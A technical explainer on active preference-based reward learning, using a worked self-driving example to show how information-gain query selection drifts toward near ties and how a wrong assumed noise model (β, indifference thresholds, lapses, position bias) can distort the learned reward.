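# How adaptive querying near ties amplifies errors in an assumed human noise model

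## Learning a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reward learning methods infer what a person values from their choices. A system shows two options, the person picks one, and the system adjusts a numerical score, the reward, so that the options the person tends to pick score higher. Engineers use these methods when a goal is hard to write as a formula and hard to demonstrate. Applications include robot arms, automated cars, film recommenders and the language models behind chat assistants.

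People tire of questions, so many systems choose each question adaptively, using earlier answers to pick the pair of options whose comparison should be most informative. People also answer inconsistently, so the system needs a noise model, an assumed rule that turns a difference in reward into a probability of choosing each option. Designers usually fix this model in advance, and it seldom matches a real person exactly. Adaptive selection often leads to near ties, which are pairs the person finds almost equally good. Choices between them depend heavily on noise and only weakly on the reward, so a faulty noise model might do more harm with adaptive questions than with non-adaptive ones.

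### Features, weights and the reward difference

An automated car might have to learn how one passenger trades speed against safety. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied a similar driving problem in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Their system generated pairs of trajectories for a person to compare, and in simulated driving it converged on the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

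A comparison, or query, is a question about which of two options a person prefers. Suppose the car represents every trip by two features: average speed, in units of 5 mph, and the smallest gap to another vehicle, in units of 5 metres. Trip A averages 65 mph with a smallest gap of 20 metres, and trip B averages 50 mph with a smallest gap of 35 metres. The difference in features, A minus B, is x = (3, −3), meaning that A is three units faster and its smallest gap is three units smaller.

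A linear reward is a weighted sum of the features. Here the two weights are positive and add up to one, so each is a share of the passenger's concern. The reward difference Δ is the first option's reward minus the second's, which for a linear reward is Δ = w·x. A hurried passenger with weight 2/3 on speed and 1/3 on the gap has Δ = 3 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = 1 and leans towards trip A. A cautious passenger with the weights reversed has Δ = −1 and leans towards trip B.

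Research systems use more than two features. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) uses a driving simulator that records speed, heading, distance from the centre of the lane and smallest distance to other vehicles. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that learns three weights, which add up to one, for speed, motion sickness and gentle acceleration. It keeps the weight on collision risk fixed, whereas the two-feature car lets the passenger's preferences change the weight on distance to other traffic.

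### The logistic choice rule

If people chose with perfect consistency, the sign of Δ would settle every answer. The usual noise model softens this into a probability:

P(A) = σ(βΔ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The rationality coefficient β sets how steep the curve is.

| Reward difference Δ | P(A) at β = 1 | P(A) at β = 2 |
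|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.97% |

Negative differences mirror these values, so at β = 1 the cautious passenger, with Δ = −1, still picks trip A 26.9% of the time. At β = 0 both answers are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the higher-reward trip approaches 1. When βΔ is close to zero, the curve is almost a straight line, P(A) ≈ 1/2 + βΔ/4. A near tie is a comparison whose reward difference is small relative to the noise, which here means that βΔ is close to zero. Whether a pair is a near tie therefore depends on the person's β as well as the reward difference. With a difference of 0.5, a person chooses the higher-reward trip 52.5% of the time at β = 0.2 and 99.3% of the time at β = 10.

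The reciprocal of β is called the temperature, so a high temperature means a lot of noise. The term comes from statistical physics, as does "Boltzmann-rational", the name many papers give to a person who follows the rule. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, give a film recommender a temperature of 0.1, which is β = 10. Bıyık and colleagues call β itself the temperature, so readers need to check which definition each paper uses.

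Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the rule, which often carries their names, in 1952 as a way to score items from paired comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train neural networks on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They noted that the difference in reward predicts which clip a person picks, much as the difference in Elo ratings predicts who wins a chess game. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the rule as the canonical reward model for language models. In robotics, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, still combine it with a linear reward, but they allow a separate β for each feature. The robot can then tell a person which features to attend to and set β to zero for the rest. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar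 (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the rule as the predominant approach and warn that real data may violate it.

The coefficient β has no meaning until the scale of the reward is fixed. In the table, a passenger who picks A 88.1% of the time could have Δ = 1 and β = 2, or Δ = 2 and β = 1. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes the general point that rescaling the reward amounts to changing the temperature. The frequency P with which a person picks A determines the product βΔ = ln(P/(1−P)), but *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) shows that recovering β itself requires knowing Δ. Most systems avoid the problem by assuming β is known.

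Designers therefore have to fix the scale. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) restricts the weight vector to a length of at most one, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes which option is better. The vector can still be shorter than one, which makes the predicted answers noisier, so the learned weights can partly substitute for β. In the car example, the weights must add up to one, so the car cannot compensate for a wrong β by scaling the reward up or down.

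The plain rule omits two quantities that describe how people answer. The indifference threshold δ is the smallest reward difference a person can perceive or act on. Bıyık and colleagues illustrate it with a car that asks whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph. The lapse rate is the chance that a person answers at random, whatever the options. Christiano and colleagues assumed it was 10%, because people still make errors even when one option is far better. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulated teacher with separate settings for β, for the reward difference below which it calls two options equal, and for a fixed chance of giving the wrong answer.

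### Reading one answer

Suppose only two rewards are possible, the hurried one and the cautious one, and the car starts by giving each a probability of one half. It shows trips A and B, and the passenger picks A. At β = 1 a hurried passenger gives that answer with probability 0.731 and a cautious one with probability 0.269. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the observed answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

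P(hurried | A) = (0.5 × 0.731) / (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.269) = 0.731

The odds have moved from even to about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. If the designers had assumed β = 2, the same answer from the passenger would have moved the odds to about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. The whole difference comes from the noise model.

The car, still at β = 1, next offers trip C, which is 10 mph faster than trip D but leaves 5 metres less room. Δ is again 1 for the hurried passenger but 0 for the cautious one. The probability of "hurried" rises from 0.73 to 0.80 if the passenger picks C and falls to 0.59 if the passenger picks D. When one trip is both a unit faster and a unit safer, both candidate rewards give Δ = 1 and predict the same answers, so the passenger's choice leaves the probabilities unchanged.

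Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that, given the weights, the noise in each answer is independent of the earlier answers. If the car had asked about A and B three times and the passenger had answered A each time, the odds would have risen to about 20 to 1, even if the passenger was only repeating one decision. Working systems apply the same arithmetic to a continuous range of weights. Bıyık and colleagues, for instance, represent this range with a sample of weight vectors.

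### Choosing the next question

An adaptive learner wraps this update in a loop:

1. Start from a probability distribution over the possible weights.
2. Compute an acquisition score for each candidate pair and show the person the pair with the highest score.
3. Read the answer and update the distribution by Bayes' rule.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new distribution, and stop when the budget of questions runs out.

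A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so learners try to select informative queries. A common acquisition score is information gain, the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about the reward from asking a given query. Christiano and colleagues instead trained several reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions disagreed most, while Mo and colleagues favour pairs whose predicted answer is closest to an even split. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues searched 500,000 pre-generated pairs to find each question. Their method looks only one question ahead because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable. They also add a stopping rule, under which the robot stops asking once the burden of the best remaining question on the person would outweigh its value.

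The learner uses the noise model twice in this loop. In step 2, it predicts answers to questions it hasn't asked yet, and in step 3, it interprets the answer it receives, as in the worked example. After the passenger first chooses A, a car that assumes β = 1 predicts that the passenger will pick C over D with probability 0.67, while a car that assumes β = 2 predicts 0.84. An acquisition score that uses these predictions changes with them, so the two cars may then ask different questions. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) describes this as a double impact, in which a wrong model can bias both the inferences and the selection of the data. If a learner picks its questions at random, a wrong noise model can bias only its inferences.

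The film recommender of Li and colleagues gives a small, harmless example of a wrong noise model affecting which questions are asked. It has ten questions to learn how a simulated viewer weighs eight film attributes, and it chooses each question by information gain from 190 possible pairs. The viewer answers without noise, but the recommender's noise model, with a temperature of 0.1, treats every answer as slightly unreliable. A pair it has already asked about therefore keeps a positive information gain, so the recommender can waste a question by repeating it and getting the same answer. The recommender still did well. Its final suggestion had an average normalised rank of 0.071 among the unseen films, where lower is better.

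### Amplification

A model is misspecified when no value of its parameters makes it match the true process. Suppose the passenger's answers follow the logistic rule with β = 1, while the car's model uses β = 2. If the weights must add up to one, no setting of them reproduces the frequencies of the passenger's answers, so the model is misspecified. Without that constraint, halving both weights would match the frequencies exactly and keep the right balance between speed and safety. An incorrect β is therefore harmful only in combination with other assumptions.

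When a learner's model is misspecified, the reward it learns can depend on the query distribution, meaning how often each kind of comparison comes up. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this by fitting a straight line to data from a parabola. A line fitted to points from only part of the range predicts badly elsewhere, but the same uneven sample does not harm a learner that assumes the correct curve. In reward learning, the counterpart of the fitted line is the best-fitting reward, which is the reward that a learner with a wrong noise model converges to as answers accumulate under a given query distribution.

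Adaptive querying amplifies the error from a wrong noise model when that error is larger than it would be under queries drawn from the situations where the reward will be used. For the car, those situations are the choices it faces on everyday trips. To test for amplification, researchers could give two copies of the car the same wrong noise model, then let one choose its questions and give the other pairs sampled from everyday trips. They would then measure how well each learned reward predicts the passenger's preferences on such trips. They would also need two copies with the correct noise model, because the car learns at different speeds from adaptive and sampled questions even when the noise model is correct. Even a serious error is not amplified if it is equally large under both kinds of question, and adaptive questions may also make the error smaller.

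Tang and colleagues use "amplification" in another sense. They split a learner's prediction error into the bias of the best available model, the error from learning on limited data, and the interaction between the two. Amplification occurs when that interaction is positive, meaning that the error from limited data tends to point the same way as the model's bias. This can happen under any method of choosing questions, including random sampling.

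## Which comparisons information gain selects

Information gain scores a candidate pair by how much the learner should learn about the reward from the answer. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, call it the state of the art for rewards with few parameters, and their method extends it to neural networks. The score favours pairs for which plausible rewards predict different answers, rather than ties as such. Once the learner has narrowed the reward down, these pairs tend to be near ties for the person.

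### The learner's uncertainty and the person's

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. If a person picks the first option with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit at p = 1/2 and falls to 0 when the answer is certain. Let p(w) be the probability that a person with weights w picks the first option, and let p̄ be the average of p(w) over the learner's current distribution of weights. Then

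information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p(w))

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the expected randomness that would remain in the person's choice even if the learner knew the weights. That randomness carries no information about the reward, so the formula subtracts it.

On average, the answer gives as much information about the weights as the weights give about the answer, so the result equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues pointed out in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) that the rearranged formula is much easier to compute. With the original formula, a learner must update its whole distribution over the weights for every possible answer to every candidate pair. With the rearranged one, it needs only the answer probabilities under its current distribution.

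The example of the car with two possible passengers illustrates both terms. In this table, β = 1 and the hurried and cautious rewards are equally likely.

| Pair | Δ if hurried | Δ if cautious | Learner's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical trips | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One trip a unit faster and a unit safer | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |
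| Trips C and D | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Trips A and B | 1 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| A and B with both differences doubled | 2 | −2 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Doubling the differences, to 30 mph and 30 metres, almost triples the gain because either passenger would then answer more reliably.

A score that used only the first term would be as high for two identical trips as for A and B. Mo and colleagues ask about the pair closest to an even split, a rule with this weakness. Maximum entropy sampling, an older method that Houlsby and colleagues discuss, has the same weakness. It works when every measurement is equally noisy, but in two-way choices the noise depends on the question, so the method can keep selecting questions whose answers are mostly noise.

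Christiano and colleagues scored each comparison by how much several reward models disagreed about it. If a fraction f of the models favours the first option, the score is f(1 − f), which peaks at an even split however small the predicted reward differences are. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared this score with information gain and concluded that disagreement was the best choice because it did best on three of their five main tasks. On a scale where 100 is the performance reached with the true reward, disagreement reached 93.5 and information gain 89.2 on a simple maze, but information gain led by 158.8 to 105.0 on a simulated kitchen task.

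### The approximation for a narrow posterior

The posterior is the learner's distribution over the weights given the answers so far. As answers accumulate, it narrows around its mean w̄. Its covariance matrix Σ describes how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are related. For a pair with feature difference x, the learner estimates the reward difference as w̄·x, with variance xᵀΣx.

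Three steps turn the exact formula into a simpler one:

1. Set p = σ(β w̄·x), the predicted probability at the mean. Near this point the logistic curve is almost straight, with slope βp(1 − p), so the variance of p(w) is about β²p²(1 − p)²·xᵀΣx.
2. Information gain is the gap between the entropy of an average and the average of the entropies. For a small spread, this gap is half the curvature of the entropy curve times the variance of p(w). With natural logarithms, the size of the curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)).
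3. Multiplying the two gives

gain ≈ ½β²p(1 − p)·xᵀΣx

The unit is now the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, reach the same expression by a more general route. They use Fisher information, which measures how sharply the answer probabilities depend on the weights. For one logistic comparison, it is β²p(1 − p)·xxᵀ. Their approximation of the gain covers a family of models that includes the logistic rule, and for a single logistic comparison it is ½ ln(1 + β²p(1 − p)·xᵀΣx). The simpler formula is an upper bound on this. They warn that the underlying approximation, which treats the posterior as a bell curve, can be arbitrarily bad, especially when data are scarce.

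Two parts of the formula vary from pair to pair. The variance xᵀΣx is large when the learner is unsure how much better one option is than the other. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at a tie, where it equals 1/4, and shrinks as the choice becomes more predictable. Suppose β = 2 and every candidate pair has xᵀΣx = 0.04, so the learner's estimate of each reward difference has a standard deviation of 0.2.

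| Expected Δ | p | Approximate gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.0200 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.0157 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.0084 |
| 1.5 | 0.953 | 0.0036 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.0014 |

The tie gives more than five times as much information gain as the pair with Δ = 1.5. For a bell-shaped posterior, the exact formula gives about 0.019 nats for the tie and 0.0038 nats for the other pair, so the approximation is close here. A pair at Δ = 1.5 could match the tie if its variance were about 5.5 times as large. The coefficient β appears in the formula as a square and also affects p, so a wrong value can change the ranking of the pairs as well as the size of their scores.

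### Three kinds of tie

The word "tie" can describe three different situations, and information gain treats them differently.

Two identical options have a feature difference of zero. They have equal value under every possible reward, so comparing them yields zero information gain, however uncertain the learner is.

The options in a split pair tie only on average. Some candidate rewards strongly favour the first option and others strongly favour the second, so the learner predicts an even split. Trips A and B are a split pair for the car. Asking a passenger to choose between them is informative, and the choice is often easy, since a passenger who is clearly hurried or clearly cautious has a definite preference.

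A true near tie is a pair of options that are nearly equal under the person's actual reward, so the person's answer is nearly a coin toss even if the options look very different. Because the reward is unknown, the learner can't identify these pairs with certainty. A split pair can also be a true near tie. For example, a passenger who weights speed and distance equally would find A and B equally good.

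The method of Houlsby and colleagues gives different scores to identical options and split pairs. It uses a bell-curve noise model instead of the logistic one, and the score depends only on the mean and variance of the learner's estimate of the reward difference. If the mean is zero, the learner predicts an even split. The gain is then zero if the variance is also zero, about 0.28 bits if the learner's standard deviation equals that of the noise in the person's comparison, and about 0.80 bits if it is five times as large.

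### From split pairs to true near ties

To see how the selection changes during learning, suppose the car doesn't know the weight on speed, a, which is between 0 and 1. The weight on distance is 1 − a. The car initially considers every value of a equally likely. The passenger is the hurried one, with a = 2/3, and β = 1.

The car can ask about A and B, for which Δ = 6a − 3, or about a new pair, E and F. Trip E is 10 mph faster than F but leaves 20 metres less room, so x = (2, −4) and Δ = 6a − 4. At the start, asking about A and B has an information gain of 0.226 nats, compared with 0.204 for E and F, so the car asks about A and B. The passenger picks A 73% of the time.

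Suppose that after many answers the posterior has a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance xᵀΣx is now 0.09 for both pairs, but they are no longer equally balanced. A and B have an expected difference of 1 and a gain of about 0.009 nats, while E and F tie at the mean and have a gain of about 0.011 nats. The car now selects E and F, and the hurried passenger is equally likely to choose either one.

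Both questions were even on average when the car chose them, but they differed in how far the true difference could lie from that average. If the learner's standard deviation for a pair's reward difference is s, and its posterior is centred near the true reward, the true difference is typically about s away from the learner's estimate. With β = 2, a difference of one standard deviation means that the person picks the better option 98% of the time if s = 2, but only 60% of the time if s = 0.2. So as the posterior narrows around the true reward, the pairs that are even on average become true near ties. If the posterior has instead narrowed around the wrong weights, the selected pairs are ties under the learned reward but may not be ties for the person.

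Information gain also depends on the variance of Δ, so a close comparison does not always have the highest gain. In the late stage, doubling the differences between A and B gives an expected Δ of 2 but quadruples the variance, and the gain rises to about 0.019 nats, more than that of E and F. Doubling the differences between E and F gives 0.045 nats, the highest of the four. When the pool of candidates is rich enough, the best late questions are therefore difficult trade-offs between very different trips. They are seldom choices between near-copies, whose small feature differences produce little variance. When the pool contains no such trade-offs, the learner may have to use a clearer comparison.

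The gains also shrink. The better of the original two questions had a gain of 0.226 nats at the start and about 0.011 later. A learner that stops when the gain no longer justifies another question may finish before most of its questions compare true near ties.

### The case that information gain asks easy questions

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) make the best-known objection to this account in *Asking Easy Questions*. They argue that information gain naturally leads to questions people can answer, and that the hard questions come from volume removal, an older score that Sadigh and colleagues used in their driving study.

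Volume removal starts with a total weight of one, spread over the candidate rewards. After an answer, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to that answer, without rescaling the total back to one. The learner picks the question with the largest expected drop in the total. For two options the expected drop is

1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)²

which has a maximum of 1/2 when the learner predicts an even split. Two identical trajectories always give an even split, so Bıyık and colleagues could prove that this trivial query is a global solution to the volume-removal problem. It gives the learner no information at all. They attribute the method's practical success to imperfect optimisation: search algorithms often stop at other, more useful queries before they find the trivial one.

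Their example compares two questions. For the first, every candidate reward predicts a 50% chance of either answer. For the second, every candidate predicts one answer with near certainty, but half predict the first answer and half predict the second. Volume removal gives both questions its maximum score. Information gain gives zero to the first and close to 1 bit to the second, which is also easier for the person to answer. Volume removal can also select pairs whose difference is below a person's indifference threshold. For example, a household robot that starts with a uniform prior over speeds from 0 to 10 m/s would ask the person to compare 4.9 and 5.1 m/s.

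Bıyık and colleagues then tested the two scores on 100 randomly drawn rewards in each of four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket and reaching with a robot arm. Learning was faster with information gain in all four. When the simulated users had to pick one of two options, they averaged 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers under information gain and 5.1 to 6.0 under volume removal, depending on the task. Allowing an "About Equal" response reduced the wrong answers under both scores. But information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than randomly chosen questions did.

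The user study had 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned through information gain.

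This is good evidence against volume removal, but it applies mostly to the early stage of learning. Bıyık and colleagues report that information gain reduced wrong answers "especially in early queries", and 15 questions may not be enough to narrow a posterior. Many pairs initially divide the candidate rewards into groups that predict confident but opposite answers, but few such pairs remain later in learning.

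In the example with β = 2 and a variance of 0.04, the learner's uncertainty at a tie is 0.693 nats and the person's expected uncertainty is 0.674, so the gain is 0.019. At Δ = 1.5, the two values are 0.201 and 0.197, so the gain is about 0.004. Information gain therefore selects the tie, even though the second question is much easier for the person. Subtracting the person's uncertainty excludes hard questions that would teach the learner nothing, such as those with identical options, but not hard questions that offer slightly more information than easier ones.

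To change this balance, Bıyık and colleagues suggest giving the person's uncertainty more weight or subtracting a penalty for questions that are hard to interpret. They also acknowledge that the accuracy of the method's model of human choice limits how well it can identify easy questions.

### When only the size of the reward is unknown

Near ties are the wrong questions for a learner that already knows the balance between the features but not the size of the reward. Suppose w = r·v, where the direction v is known and the size r has a mean r̄ and a small standard deviation τ. The learner's uncertainty about a reward difference is then proportional to the expected difference Δ itself, and the approximation becomes

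gain ≈ ½(τ/r̄)²·(βΔ)²p(1 − p)

The information gain is zero at a tie. If a person's balance of preferences is known, they choose evenly between tied options whatever the size of the reward, so their answer gives no information about that size. When the reward difference is large, the person almost always chooses the better option, so the answer again gives little information. The gain peaks at βΔ ≈ 2.4, where the person picks the better option about 92% of the time. With β = 2, this is a reward difference of 1.2.

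Statisticians face a related problem when choosing doses for an experiment with a yes-or-no outcome. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) considers a logistic curve whose position and steepness are both unknown. The best design under a standard criterion puts its test points where βΔ would be about ±1.54, or probabilities of 82% and 18%. This is a compromise between points at 50%, which are best for locating the curve, and points further out, which are needed to measure its steepness.

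The exception applies to learners that leave the length of the weight vector free or estimate β along with the reward, so they have a reason to mix near ties with clearer choices. It does not apply to the car, whose weights must add up to one.

### Information gain in 2026

Recent systems still select questions by this rule. In October 2026, Merker and colleagues used the same formula as Bıyık and colleagues but changed the robot's starting distribution. Their robot first learns from demonstrations and diagnoses which features the person taught well, which they neglected and which are irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, treats every weight on a neglected feature as equally plausible and sets the irrelevant weights close to zero. This makes xᵀΣx large for pairs that differ in the neglected features, so information gain selects those pairs.

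In two simulated robot-arm tasks, the new starting distribution improved the reward of the selected behaviour by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with information gain that started from the unmodified demonstrations. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions. A study with 12 participants, who answered ten questions per task, also found a significant benefit. These results are from early in learning, when the learner is still very uncertain about the neglected features and there are many split pairs.

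Other researchers have changed what the learner tries to find out. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) criticizes information gain for treating all uncertainty about the weights equally, even when a weight affects only a few of the choices the system will face. In the approximation, xᵀΣx measures how unsure the learner is about the pair on offer, but not how often similar choices will come up later. The paper replaces information gain with scores based on how similarly two rewards behave in the intended setting. These scores beat information gain when a reward learned in one simulated setting had to work in another.

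*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) describes a method that asks clinicians to compare pairs of patient outcomes. The candidate pairs come from outcomes observed in real patients, which keeps the questions clinically realistic. The method selects the comparison with the largest expected information gain about treatment effects, averaged over the patients for whom the results are intended.

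## What the noise model assumes near a tie

Under the logistic rule, an exact tie gives P(A) = 1/2 for every β. The assumed β still matters at a tie because it determines how much the answer shifts the learner's estimate.

### Probability, slope and information

The probability p that the person picks the better option changes with β at the rate Δσ′(βΔ), where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function and equals p(1 − p). The rate is zero at a tie, where Δ is zero, and close to zero for very unequal options, where the person already picks the better one almost every time. For a given β, the rate peaks at βΔ ≈ 1.54, where the person picks the better option about 82% of the time. A designer who wants to measure someone's β should therefore ask fairly easy questions with known reward differences.

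The table compares a person whose β is 1 with a person whose β is 2. The information columns give the Fisher information about Δ in one answer, β²p(1 − p). With n answers, the variance of an estimate of Δ is approximately 1/[nβ²p(1 − p)].

| Reward difference Δ | Gap between their P(A) (percentage points) | Information at β = 1 | Information at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 10.9 | 0.235 | 0.786 |
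| 1 | 15.0 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| 1.5 | 13.5 | 0.149 | 0.181 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 0.105 | 0.071 |

At the tie, the two people give the same answers with the same frequencies, but an answer from the more precise person contains four times as much information because that person's P(A) changes twice as fast with the reward difference. Near a tie, P(A) rises by β/4 for each unit of reward difference, and the information in an answer is four times the square of that slope, or β²/4. A person half as precise as the learner assumes therefore provides a quarter of the assumed information. To estimate a small reward difference with a standard error of 0.2, a learner needs about 25 answers from a person with β = 2 and about 100 from a person with β = 1.

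Someone who flips a coin whenever the difference is below an indifference threshold δ chooses each option with probability 1/2 throughout that range, so a single answer contains no information about which option is better. A learner that assumes the logistic rule with β = 2 still treats the answer as informative. Repeating the question many times would reveal an even split, which would show that the difference is below δ but not where in that range it lies.

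### Reading the size of a gap from errors

A learner infers how much better one option is from how often the person picks the worse one. That frequency gives βΔ, and dividing by the assumed β gives the reward difference Δ. Real systems seldom repeat a question, so they pool answers to many pairs with the same features and fit weights to match the observed error rates.

This method fails with a person who never makes mistakes. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues point out in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a perfectly rational teacher always picks the better option, which reveals the sign of Δ but not its size. They let a learner choose which of 21 simulated teachers to ask, with β values spread evenly from 0 to 4. The learner had to find three weights for recommending restaurants (cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness) from comparisons of random pairs. Over 100 questions,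 picking the teacher with the largest expected improvement worked better than always asking the most rational one. The learner first asked precise teachers, who quickly settled which options were better, then noisier ones to find out by how much.

The table shows the same effect. At Δ = 2, an answer from the person with β = 1 is more informative than one from the person with β = 2, because the person with β = 2 almost never errs. At a tie, the person with the higher β is always more informative. Barnett and colleagues also found that a higher β was better when the learner's belief about the reward difference was centred on zero, but their learner knew every teacher's β. A learner with the wrong β would infer gaps of the wrong size from the same error rates.

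### What comparisons cannot reveal about β

Comparisons alone cannot separate β from the scale of the reward. Economists face the same problem in discrete choice experiments, which ask people to choose between described products or policies. Their standard models fix the variance of the noise in advance. *A Cautionary Note on Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Carson, Louviere and Wasi, 2009) notes that if the true variance is smaller than the fixed value, all the estimated coefficients are too large by the same factor. An estimate of willingness to pay can still be correct, because it is a ratio of coefficients and the factor cancels.

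A wrong β does harm when something else fixes the scale, such as a rule that the car's weights add up to one. A prior that favours weights of a particular size has a similar effect, but its influence fades as answers accumulate. The scale also matters if the system later uses the size of the reward. Suppose the car adds the learned reward to a fixed penalty for collision risk. If it assumes β = 2 for a passenger whose β is 1, it learns weights half as large as they should be, so the penalty counts twice as much as it should relative to the passenger's preferences.

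Rescaling cannot correct for noise that varies between questions. Suppose the hurried passenger, with weights of 2/3 on speed and 1/3 on distance, answers questions about speed with β = 2 and questions about distance with β = 1. If two trips differ only by one unit of speed, the passenger picks the faster one 79% of the time. If they differ only by one unit of distance, the passenger picks the roomier one 58% of the time. A learner that uses one β for both questions estimates that speed matters four times as much as distance, when it matters only twice as much. The system of Merker and colleagues, which has a separate β for each feature, could represent this passenger.

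Noise can also differ between kinds of feedback. In their later work on combining demonstrations with comparisons, Bıyık and colleagues gave demonstrations their own rationality coefficient. If the ratio between the two coefficients is wrong, the learner overweights one kind of evidence, whatever the scale of the reward.

### The "About Equal" response

A system can let people say that they see no difference. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues model a person who may choose A, B or "About Equal". With β = 1, their formulas are

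P(A) = σ(Δ − δ)

P(B) = σ(−Δ − δ)

P(About Equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

For other values of β, βΔ replaces Δ. When δ is zero, the third probability is zero and the other two follow the plain logistic rule. The next table uses δ = 1, the value used in their simulations.

| Reward difference Δ | A | About Equal | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.9% | 46.2% | 26.9% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 38.1% | 11.9% |
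| 2 | 73.1% | 22.2% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 95.3% | 4.1% | 0.7% |

The threshold δ in this model is soft. When δ = 1, the person says "About Equal" less than half the time at an exact tie, and still does so in more than a fifth of cases when the difference between the options is twice the threshold. The share of "About Equal" answers at a tie is (e^δ − 1)/(e^δ + 1), which is 24% for δ = 0.5 and 76% for δ = 2.

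The third response, "About Equal", makes near ties more informative. If a person with δ = 1 must pick A or B, and flips a fair coin whenever "About Equal" would have been the answer, one answer at a tie carries 0.155 of information about Δ. Allowing "About Equal" raises this to 0.287, because the remaining choices of A and B no longer include coin flips. In an appendix, Bıyık and colleagues extend the method to learn δ and β along with the reward. They report that an unknown δ caused no trouble in practice.

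### Which errors act near a tie

Other departures from the logistic rule also affect choices at particular distances from a tie. The next table starts with a person whose β is 2 and changes one thing at a time. Each entry is the probability of picking the first option.

| Behaviour | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.2 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic rule, β = 2 | 50.0% | 59.9% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| Flips a coin if the difference is below 0.3 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
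| Picks the first option if the difference is below 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| Always leans towards the first option (adds 0.4 to βΔ) | 59.9% | 69.0% | 91.7% | 98.8% |
| Answers at random 10% of the time | 50.0% | 58.9% | 84.3% | 93.4% |
| Has β = 1 instead of 2 | 50.0% | 55.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% |

Thresholds and tie-breaking habits affect only close comparisons. A position bias, such as a constant lean towards the first option, applies to every comparison but changes answers mainly near ties. It also shifts the point at which the person chooses each option half the time. In the table, this even split occurs when the first option is worse by 0.2, and asking more questions in the same order would never reveal the mistake. Randomising the order turns this bias into a little extra noise, which lowers the slope at the tie by only about 4% in this example.

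Random lapses, by contrast, have their largest effect on easy questions. If the person answers at random a tenth of the time, the split at a tie stays even and the slope there falls by only 10%. But with β = 2 and Δ = 4, the probability of choosing the worse option rises from the 0.03% predicted by the logistic rule to 5%, about 150 times as high. A learner that ignores lapses can therefore draw a drastic conclusion from one mistake on an easy question. Asking mostly near ties reduces this risk but makes the learner depend more on its assumptions about thresholds and habits.

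### How people judge small differences

Experiments on perception can test the shape of the curve directly because the experimenter knows the true difference. In *The random thickness of indifference*, Duffy and Smith (2024) paid 113 people to pick the longer of two lines on a screen. The longer line was always 240 pixels and appeared on a random side, and the other was 1 to 30 pixels shorter. Participants knew that one line was always longer. They judged each of 12 pairs ten times. Five times they had to pick a line, and five times they could instead express indifference and let the computer flip a coin.

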